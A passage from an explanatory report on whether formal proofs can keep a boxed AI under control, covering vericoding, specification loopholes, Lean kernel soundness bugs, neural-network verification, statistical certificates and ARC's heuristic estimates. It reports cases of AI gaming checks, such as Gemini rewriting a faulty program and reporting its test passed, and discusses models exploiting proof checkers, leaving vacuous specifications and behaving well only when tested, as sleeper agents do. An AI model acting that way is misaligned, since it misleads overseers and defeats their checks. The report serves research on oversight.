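Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so no extra assumption had slipped in.

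None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument, so people can rely on a proof that nobody has read in full, even one written by a system better at mathematics than they are.

### From mathematics to software

In Dougherty's prototype, an AI writes both a program and a proof that it meets a person's specification, which Tegmark calls "vericoding". In the 2025 talk, Tegmark gave success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny's rate is higher than Lean's partly because its verifier fills in many steps that a model working in Lean has to supply. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, more than half of them in Lean, according to the newsletter *can we secure ai with formal methods november december 2025*.

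Tegmark also reported a 96% success rate on an easier task, in which the AI only completes the proof for an existing program. That figure counts a problem as solved if any model solved it. The best single model reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

These rates describe models from 2025, and a system that can write 17 million valid lines of Lean is clearly more capable than they were. Projects from 2026 give a better idea of what AI can do with real software. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by Lean's creator, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in proof translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the result correct for every possible input. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes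 using AI to prove properties of cryptographic code written in Rust.

Soon after the zlib proof, Kiran Gopinathan used Claude to attack the verified program with unusual inputs, and described the result in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. An extract at jmason.ie (2026) reports no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million runs. Gopinathan found two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run. The modelling gap is the same whether a person or an AI writes the proof.

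### Who writes the statement

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case for trusting a machine, because everyone already agreed on what it means. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. The formal version depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and a mistake there could have made the theorem worthless. But mathematicians had already used Mathlib's definitions in this area for other work, where a mistake would probably have caused problems first. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), for example, reports a proof of Dirichlet's classical theorem on primes alongside the formal statement of the hypothesis.

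A sandbox has no such history. Noninterference also fits on one line, but it relies on definitions of what the AI controls and what an observer sees, which have to describe a whole machine. Those definitions are new, and nobody has used them for anything else. Even short specifications can contain mistakes, as the 1 × n loophole in Kumar's factoring box showed.

Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that software is also messier than mathematics. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier check the answer while the human checks the question, and suspects that people may not be able to delegate the second job. Reading an English explanation is not as good as reading the formal statement. In October 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, does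 not correspond to the paper published with it. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But overseers who read only the English description of a sandbox theorem could be approving a different theorem from the one that was proved.

### A safety condition about nothing

If the specification is long, overseers will be tempted to let AI write it too. Moon and Varshney did this, with precautions, when they verified the PocketFlow agent framework.

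Moon and Varshney's first concern was that an AI that could see the framework's code might write a safety condition that only described what the code does. If the code reads any file the model names, then "the framework reads the file the model names" is easy to prove but useless for safety. The researchers therefore used an information barrier. The AI that wrote the safety condition saw a description of the interface and a general template for such conditions, but none of the code. Later steps had access to the code but could not change the condition.

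Each specification then had to pass three checks before the final proof:

1. Dafny had to be able to read the specification and confirm that its types matched, within 30 seconds.
2. The pipeline removed nearly all the content from the invariants and the supporting proofs. Verification had to fail. If it still succeeded, the specification was vacuous, meaning that it demanded nothing.
3. An AI put a plausible mistake into the proof file. Verification had to fail again, since a specification that accepts a faulty model can't tell a good one from a bad one.

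Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline without the barrier. One of their two test agents retrieved documents to answer questions, and the template had no field for recording these retrievals. With the barrier, the AI used an existing field as a substitute, so the safety condition still applied to something. Without it, the AI could see that the template did not fit the code, and it left that field empty. The condition then held for every item in a list that was always empty, just as every passenger on an empty bus has a ticket. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three checks.

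The checks missed the problem because they examined the invariants the proof relies on, not each safety condition separately. Moon and Varshney propose also checking, for every condition, that the system can reach a state where the condition applies to something. They made only four runs, and the evidence for the barrier's advantage here comes from a single case. The AI didn't need to be malicious to leave this hole, but one that wanted to could leave one deliberately.

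Overseers could also test the specification by breaking the framework on purpose. For example, they could delete the line that checks whether a path starts with /work/, then try to prove the altered framework safe. A good specification makes that proof impossible. The vacuous specification would still have allowed it, because its list would still have been empty, and this would have shown the overseers that something was wrong. Moon and Varshney's third check didn't test this, because it altered only the proof file.

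Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, in *Escaping the Quicksand*, recommend writing specifications that a computer can run as tests. Given a record of what a system did, such a test shows whether the specification allows that behaviour. Overseers could collect records of every kind of escape they can think of and check that the specification rejects each one. This covers only escapes that somebody has imagined, but it can expose a bad specification before anyone relies on a proof.

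### Proving the wrong thing about the right system

A prover can also change the system it is supposed to verify. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported success. Similarly, an AI verifying a sandbox might produce a model of the boundary that leaves out the flawed component.

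An AI could also make a theorem useless in a subtler way, through its assumptions. A theorem might state that no data leave the box if every device follows certain rules. If the rules contradict each other, no machine can satisfy them, so the theorem is true but applies to no machine. A proof checker would still accept the proof, because the rules are assumed in the theorem's statement. The overseers can rule out a contradiction by requiring the prover to supply an example that satisfies all the assumptions together, but they still have to judge whether the real machine satisfies them.

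Deriving the model automatically from the real code leaves the prover much less freedom. Klaus and colleagues use tools that translate Rust into Lean, so people have to trust those tools. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod warn that much of the necessary groundwork is missing. Proving something about C code requires a precise account of what C programs mean, and no specification language for C is nearly as well established as C itself. They estimate that this groundwork would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of current spending on AI.

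### Flaws in the checker

Lean has a large, extensible part that turns what people or AIs write into basic logical steps, and a small kernel that checks those steps. Its proofs can be trusted only if the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. If the kernel accepts a proof of even one contradiction, then any statement can be proved from it, including the statement that a particular sandbox has no holes.

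In July 2026, Ramana Kumar, who built the verified factoring box, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, but it was false.

The proof defined a data type with a parameter that none of the type's fields used. While processing the definition, the kernel built a second type without this parameter, so it never checked what the parameter contained. An invalid expression hidden there led to a contradiction. De Moura explains, in an account quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that the old version of nanoda did check this spot but accepted the hidden expression because of an unrelated bug.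 The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug in the kernel.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof had to exploit a different bug in each of two programs. That is fair, but a single AI-assisted proof did exploit both. Different checkers can also share bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

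Other flaws emerged in the same few months:

- Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026). Lean's recommended procedure for checking dishonest proofs was not affected, but the Collatz bug, six days later, got past that procedure too, as the next notes from Lean (2026) acknowledge.
- The official kernel could treat two different expressions as equal if they had the same hash, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that kernels built independently rejected the resulting proof.
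- Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented an absurdly short "proof" that Lean marked as correct. The flaw was in a function that cuts up strings of text, outside the kernel.

Proof assistants other than Lean have also had soundness bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle, the system used for seL4's proofs, has had them. Agda's developers had closed 74 reports of proofs of false statements by early 2026 and still had nine open.

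For decades, these bugs hardly mattered, because a mathematician gains nothing by fooling a proof checker. But developers train AI models by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts, so a false proof that gets through earns the same reward as a true one. A model could learn to exploit the checker without any plan to escape.

A Lean file can also run arbitrary programs while Lean processes it. If the overseers open a boxed AI's proof file in the ordinary way, they run the AI's code on their own computer. Comparator avoids this by processing the file inside a sandbox and exporting the bare logical steps, which can't run anything. It then compares the proved statement with a trusted copy and checks the steps. Checking a proof about a sandbox this way requires a sandbox, but the overseers could avoid that by having the AI submit only the bare steps.

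The Riemann proof had better protection than this. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof's certifiers worked from such an export, and that two of their checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those formal proofs assume that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. The overseers of a sandbox could use the same checkers.

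Specialists disagree about whether all this will be enough. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* records a $256 bet between two of them on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. One bets that it will happen, expecting training to produce models that cheat in ways people can't spot. The other, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, expects more bugs and more cheating but thinks experts would catch a false proof quickly, because they can examine the exported steps in many different ways and a trick that gets past one tool usually looks odd in another. The reviewer still worries about tricks buried in enormous proofs, and admits that this argument offers little reassurance about errors in the statement itself.

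## Why a neural network resists the proofs that software allows

No rule about the sandbox's boundary can distinguish an honest answer from a manipulative one. Overseers who want advice that no machine can check would therefore also need to prove that the model itself is not trying to mislead them or escape.

Nobody has proved anything like that about a language model, or even knows how to write the theorem down. Researchers can state much simpler properties of networks, but they can prove these only for small networks or very narrow ranges of inputs.

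### Weights without reasons

The program that runs a language model is short and does little besides multiplying and adding. People could verify it as they verified seL4, but the proof would only establish that the computer multiplies the right numbers. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that training sets through a huge series of small adjustments that reduce the model's errors on examples.

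The seL4 kernel has parts with separate jobs, and its programmers knew why they wrote each line and which invariants had to hold. The seL4 team could build its proof on this knowledge. A neural network's weights come with none of this. Nobody chose any particular weight for a purpose, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. To use reasons in a proof about a network, someone has to discover them first, which is the idea behind compact proofs. Retraining also changes the weights, so the proof has to start again.

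Stating the theorem is at least as hard as proving it. A formula about a network can refer to its inputs, weights and outputs. This is enough for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so an engineer can write down which advice is wrong in which situation.

"Does not try to escape" has no such formal translation. The word "try" refers to an aim, and nobody knows which patterns in the weights amount to one. A list of forbidden outputs, such as commands that open a network connection, would be an inadequate substitute, because the same command may be an attack in one task and what the user asked for in another. A model could also persuade a person to type the command instead.

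Researchers therefore prove a simpler kind of statement, that every input in one set produces an output in another. The most common example is robustness, which means that a network still gives an image the same label when every pixel changes slightly.

### Searching every case

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons. Each one calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, so relu(x) is the larger of x and 0. Here is a network with two of them:

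y = relu(x) + relu(−x), for x between −1 and 1

If x is positive, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. So y is the distance of x from zero, and its true range is 0 to 1.

Exact verification of a ReLU network relies on each neuron being either on or off. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula whose largest value is easy to find. But n neurons can have up to 2^n on-off patterns, so the 300 neurons in each ACAS Xu network allow up to about 2 × 10^90. Although exact verifiers rule out large groups of patterns at once, the first attempts on these networks still took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

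In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues, who did that early work on ACAS Xu, proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as solving any of a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. One of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c".

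A ReLU network can represent such a puzzle, with 1 meaning true and 0 meaning false. The neuron relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 if the condition above fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron for each condition, their outputs sum to zero only when every condition holds. Inputs might also fall between 0 and 1, so the network needs a penalty for those values. For an input a, the penalty relu(a) − relu(2a − 1) is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and the network sums these penalties over all inputs. Some input makes both sums zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact verifier for every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

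Verification researchers now test their tools on networks of this kind, because they know the right answers in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100, half with solutions and half without.

Like the result on the halting problem, the theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out fast proofs about particular networks. But nobody trains a frontier model to be easy to verify, whereas engineers can write a gate to be simple.

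### Passing bounds from layer to layer

Most large-scale verifiers avoid listing cases by calculating a range for each neuron and passing these ranges forward through the network. The ranges may be too wide but never too narrow. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if the overestimate satisfies a property, the real network must satisfy it too.

The simplest version uses intervals. In the two-neuron network, relu(x) is between 0 and 1, and so is relu(−x). Adding the intervals gives a range of 0 to 2 for y, twice as wide as the true range, because the calculation treats the neurons as independent even though they can never both be on. A verifier using these bounds could prove that y never exceeds 2, but it could not prove the true claim that y never exceeds 1.5.

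The error grows with depth. Suppose the next layer calculates 2y − 1 and passes the result through two more neurons of the same kind. The true value of 2y − 1 is between −1 and 1, so the output is again between 0 and 1. But the interval method starts from the range 0 to 2, so it calculates a range of −1 to 3. One neuron can then apparently reach 3 and the other 1, giving an output range of 0 to 4. Each repetition doubles the upper bound. After ten rounds it is 1,024, while the true output never exceeds 1.

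Better methods track how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels and the sum is 1, the correct maximum. But a straight line can't follow the bend in a ReLU. At x = 0 the first bound allows a value of ½, although the neuron outputs 0, and such errors accumulate in more complicated networks.

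The verifier can then divide the range. For x between 0 and 1, relu(−x) is always 0, so even simple intervals give the right answer of 0 to 1. They also give the right answer for the other half. The best tools in the 2026 competition combine line-based bounds with this kind of splitting and run on graphics processors. But each split can double the number of cases, so a verifier that has to split too often again faces an exponential search.

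### What the best verifiers can handle

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%). The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. These are good results, but the networks are small or the questions are narrow. The first four networks in the table come from the competition, and the last comes from separate work on language models.

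| Network | Weights | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | Small rewordings of a sentence get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | The turning advice is right for a range of flight conditions |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label if some or all pixels change slightly |
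| GPT-2, smallest version | 124 million | The predicted next token stays the same after a very small disturbance |

The proof for the sentence classifier, the system that sounds closest to a chatbot, covers only what happens after a separate language model has turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The vision transformers belong to the same family of networks as language models, but their designers gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. They label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

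By comparison, DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as this version of GPT-2. The leading companies generally keep the sizes of their newest models secret. Memory is one practical limit on proofs about large models, because standard tools have to fit the weights and the bounds on a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods used to train large models to spread the weights and bounds over several processors, but more memory doesn't make the bounds tighter.

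Training a network to be verifiable helps only partly. One image classifier in the competition was trained this way and labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but a leading verifier could prove robustness for only 66% of them.

Verifiers can also be wrong. One unfinished tool gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers because of a late bug, a more established one gave 94, and the competition's winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope future competitions will require tools to supply a proof that others can check whenever they report that a property holds. Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real networks round after every operation, so a result very close to the limit can depend on which software runs the network.

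### Transformers

Language models are transformers, whose "attention" layers make bounds harder to calculate because they multiply numbers that depend on the same input. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, then x × x is between 0 and 1, but an interval method that treats the two factors as independent gives −1 to 1.

Attention also assigns weights that must add up to 1. Suppose that, of three weights, the first is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow the second weight to be as large as the first. But the three minimums already add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* to show why their verifier tracks the total.

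Researchers used a verifier to check whether a disturbance to the input could change the most likely next token of the smallest GPT-2 model. They proved that it could not for 45 of 50 inputs when they considered only the 20 most likely tokens. That number fell to 20 inputs when they included all of the roughly 50,000 tokens GPT-2 can produce.

The disturbances were also tiny. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues changed those numbers by less than a tenth of the change needed to turn one token into its nearest neighbour. No change of wording is that small, so the result doesn't show what GPT-2 does with a different sentence. It also depends on an estimate rather than a fully proved bound. They made the estimate from sampled inputs and doubled it for safety. Attacks on 450 cases found no counterexample, but such tests can't prove that none exists.

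Even a perfect verifier may be unable to prove that a language model is robust to real changes of wording, because the model may not be robust to them. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed 21% of the time.

Other work is similarly limited. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers only encoders, the part of a transformer that can classify text but does not write it. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model, so they analyse one layer at a time. They hope eventually to join these results by proving that every possible output of one block of layers is within the range assumed in the next block's proof. This would give the network something like the modules of ordinary software. At one layer of GPT-2, the range they could handle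 was still about five times too small.

Even a perfect robustness proof covers only inputs close to one chosen input. Overseers would want to know how the network behaves on every possible prompt, and GPT-2 has about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

### Certificates for language models

Some researchers avoid analyzing the inside of the network. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt passes a test. The test can be any fixed program that reads the reply, such as a toxicity classifier.

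Suppose a model begins its reply with "Sorry" 70% of the time, with "Sure" 20% of the time and with something else the other 10%. If every reply that begins with "Sorry" passes the test and every one that begins with "Sure" fails, the probability of passing is at least 70%. It is at most 80%, because the remaining 10% of replies, still unexplored, might all pass. BEAVER computes such limits by building a tree of possible replies, token by token, and always exploring the most probable unfinished branch next. The limits hold whenever it stops. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order of exploration needs fewer runs of the model to settle every branch above a chosen probability.

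BEAVER works on much larger models than the methods based on bounds, because it only has to run the model. Wadhwa and colleagues tested models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, taking about two minutes per prompt. But they limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens, because the number of branches grows very quickly with length. An agent may write many thousands of tokens in one job. The limits BEAVER calculates also apply only to the chosen test. Nobody has a program that can detect manipulation, so BEAVER cannot show that a model is free of it.

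The method was also tested on two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. The experiment used only ten prompts for each task, but it suggests that overseers who read the reasoning cannot assume the answer will match it.

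To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 at random from a stated distribution, which combined ordinary requests with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt risky if the reply had more than a 10% chance of failing the test. For three of the five models, they could say with 95% confidence that at least 83% of the prompts in the toxicity distribution were risky. They proved the result for each sampled prompt and used sampling theory to extend the results to the rest of the distribution, which makes this a statistical certificate.

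Overseers need the opposite certificate, showing that few prompts are risky. Suppose a better model was found safe on all 300 prompts. If a fraction p of the distribution were unsafe, the chance that all 300 prompts missed that fraction would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So the overseers could say with 95% confidence only that at most about 1% of prompts are unsafe, and a "safe" prompt may still produce a bad reply up to 10% of the time. Lowering the 1% limit to one in a million would take about three million prompts, or nearly six months on one processor at the speed Wadhwa and colleagues report.

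### A model that can tell the difference

A statistical certificate applies only to prompts from the distribution that the overseers sampled. A model might behave perfectly unless a prompt contains evidence that somebody has left an internet connection open. If no prompt in the distribution contains such evidence, this model would get the same certificate as a harmless one, and the certificate would be correct for both.

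Moon and Varshney cite research on "sleeper agents", models that kept a hidden behaviour through safety training by distinguishing training from real use. A model could do this without a planted signal, because test prompts may be tidier than real ones, mention companies that do not exist, or lack the long history of a real project. Overseers can correct the differences they notice, but a system smarter than they are may find others. A boundary proof avoids this problem because it covers every action the model could request, whatever prompted it.

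Overseers could improve the test by sampling prompts from real use, but the sample would probably miss rare opportunities. If one prompt in a million reveals an open connection, a sample of 300 has about a 0.03% chance of including one. An agent also helps to write its own future prompts, because its notes and the results of its actions become part of what it reads next. It could therefore choose actions that create a situation the overseers never sampled.

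## Whether interpretability could supply the missing guarantees

The best network verifiers treat a network as a large formula and calculate limits on its output, making little use of what the network has learned to do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what a network has learned by identifying the computations that its parts perform. If overseers had a good enough explanation of the sandboxed model, they might be able to prove things about the model, estimate how often it would do harm, or run the explanation instead of the model. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on networks far smaller than a language model.

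### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a network on all 64^4 possible sequences, about 17 million, proves its accuracy. But each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64, and 20 numbers give about 10^36 sequences. Gross and colleagues wanted a compact proof, meaning one much shorter than checking every input.

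They started by working out how the networks find the answer. Each has a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. Larger numbers get more weight, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 49, 49, 49, 50, for example, the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53% of the weight, slightly more than the three 49s combined.

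This explanation allows one check to cover many sequences. Take the sequence 12, 50, 30, 7. The network is right if 50 scores higher than every rival answer. Because attention is a weighted average, there is a quantity L that is positive exactly when 50 beats a given rival, and that is a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. The last number has to stay fixed, because it influences the weights of the others. If the order of the rest makes no difference, then:

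L(12, 50, 30, 7) = ½ × [L(12, 50, 12, 7) + L(30, 50, 30, 7)]

If both terms on the right are positive, so is the one on the left. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64^3 (about 262,000) ways to choose these, and longer sequences hardly increase the total. Order makes a slight difference in the real networks, so the proof assumes the worst case for it.

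Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: the brute-force check, this one, and 100 that need even less computing. The shortest rely on more of the explanation, such as the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. They also have to combine limits carefully. When two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, adding their separate worst cases gives too loose a limit, as in the interval method. Moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before adding them avoids most of this looseness.

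| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof that uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but combining limits carelessly | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With even less computation, the proved accuracy falls quickly, although the networks' actual accuracy doesn't change. Among proofs of similar length, the proved accuracy was closer to the actual accuracy for networks that fitted the simple explanation better. A proof can therefore test an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging any mechanistic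 explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

### Small errors that add up

The shorter proofs lose accuracy mostly because of what the explanation leaves out. In these networks, one simple pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest looks like random noise and has almost no effect on the answers, but a proof cannot leave it out without showing that it is harmless.

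Suppose an answer scores 2 points higher than any alternative, and the explanation leaves out 1,000 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.3, too small to change the answer. But a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for all 1,000 effects pointing the same way, which would total 10 points, more than enough to erase the lead.

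A similar problem arose with the attention weights, which come from multiplying several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof established almost nothing. The network was small enough that they could multiply the matrices together and examine the result directly. Larger networks have non-linear steps between the matrices, such as ReLU neurons, so there may be no way to see how the errors combine that takes less computation than running the network on every input.

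Quinn Dougherty, who built the prototype box that accepts only proved programs, considers the work roughly a negative result. Dougherty thinks it was the last good chance of formally verifying neural networks in the time available, and that it showed the proofs would take too much computation for any real model. Even for a toy task on a toy transformer, the computation required was only slightly below cubic.

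Gross partly agrees, saying in *40*, an interview by Filan (2025), that proofs about the models companies now deploy will not happen unless developers retrain those models for the purpose. But Gross has found no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs if a developer is willing to change the model, which might be worthwhile where the stakes are extremely high. Extra training could suppress noise that serves no function. Other noise comes from parts that are useful elsewhere, so the developer would have to arrange those parts systematically. For example, a network may store 50,000 concepts as random directions that are all nearly at right angles to each other. A proof has to compare about 1.25 billion pairs to confirm this, whereas a regular arrangement could guarantee it by design.

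Gross has also supervised work on proofs that use crosscoders. A crosscoder describes the activity in all of a network's layers as a combination of "features", patterns that people can often match to a concept. The proof would examine pairs of features instead of every input. Neither Gross nor Filan could work out during the interview whether this would take less computation than running the model on all the data.

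Researchers would also have to choose what to prove, since high accuracy on a set of questions doesn't show that a model can't escape. Gross suggests a theorem such as "for any text up to a certain length, a second model that inspects the output will call it safe". People shouldn't rely on the second model's opinion. Gross hopes that a short proof would show them why the outputs look safe, so that they could judge whether the reason is good. That would be valuable, but the assurance would then come from their judgment rather than from the theorem.

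### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, concluded from that work that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, everybody expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, because there is no known reason for any digit to be more common than another, but nobody has proved it.

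ARC's alternative is the heuristic argument, which gives a best guess by assuming that there is no structure except where somebody has pointed it out. For the 1,000 small effects, it would estimate a total of about 0.3 in size instead of allowing for 10. Unlike a proof, the estimate would have to change if somebody showed that the effects all had the same sign. ARC wrote a heuristic argument for the networks that pick the largest number, following the outline of the 34-million-operation proof but estimating the errors instead of assuming the worst. The result was much closer to the true accuracy than any of the compact proofs.

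According to the Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, an estimator given a proof that a quantity lies between two limits should return an estimate between them.

A heuristic argument also needs a measure of how much it leaves unexplained, and ARC's is called surprise accounting. One example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, or 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, lowers the total to about 107 bits, including one for the observation itself. The full explanation is that the circuit's lower half computes the opposite of its upper half, so one of them is always true. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise. For a trained network, an explanation counts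 as complete when its total is no more than the amount of selection that training put into the weights.

### Failures too rare to sample

Heuristic arguments could be most useful for a box in estimating how often failures occur when they are too rare to turn up in tests. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if a model's output meets three conditions. If each condition is met for one input in a million, and the conditions are independent, all three are met for one input in 10^18. Testers would need about 10^18 runs to estimate that rate by sampling. Somebody who understood the structure could estimate the three rates separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

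The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the three conditions are independent. If a model that was trying to escape would meet all three at once, the true rate could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. ARC replies that such a link would have a cause somewhere in the network, and that a thorough enough search would find it. Mathematicians and physicists similarly believe that striking patterns always have a reason. This belief may well be true, but the search also has to succeed, and the people conducting it need a way to know when they are finished.

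ARC does strictly forbid its estimators from assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose there is reason to expect a model's average output to be 0, but the model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A pollster would conclude that the average is close to 1. ARC's estimator would count the 100 ones but keep using 0 for all the other inputs until given a structural reason to change. This makes sense for a model that might behave well only when it detects a test, though it seems perverse for ordinary statistics.

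ARC conjectures that an estimator of this kind, given a suitable short explanation, can always be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC had earlier tried to estimate rare outputs directly. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, reports that methods that looked inside the model beat naive sampling, and that the team then moved to simpler networks where it could develop the theory. By late 2025 ARC had methods for several problems with random components, such as estimating how often a random logic puzzle's conditions are all satisfied.

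*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this to neural networks, though only to plain ones with random weights. Its method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron follows the standard bell curve, its average output can be calculated in advance as 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input roughly follows another bell curve. The method calculates averages, spreads and correlations layer by layer, and can track more complicated correlations for greater accuracy.

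In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the new method beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They did especially well on rare events. With only enough compute for about 5,700 samples, sampling is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,700. The new method's error was under 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative until the events were nearly as rare as one in 57 million.

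Overseers would want such a tool for a language model. But the method works well only when weights are random, and training selects very unusual weights. It also loses its advantage in deeper networks unless they are wider too. Wu and colleagues successfully used it to train a tiny network to imitate another, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

Trained networks have proved much harder, even at very small sizes. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presented networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 weights, which handles lists of three. Despite substantial effort, they failed to reach the same understanding of one with 432 weights, which handles lists of ten. They identified what five of its 16 hidden neurons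 do (one, for example, keeps track of the largest number so far), but most of the others have too many connections to separate. This network has less than a billionth as many weights as DeepSeek-V3, yet ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on it.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks every behaviour of a network very probably has an explanation, but that finding it is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. If the approach is going to fail, ARC may well know within a year.

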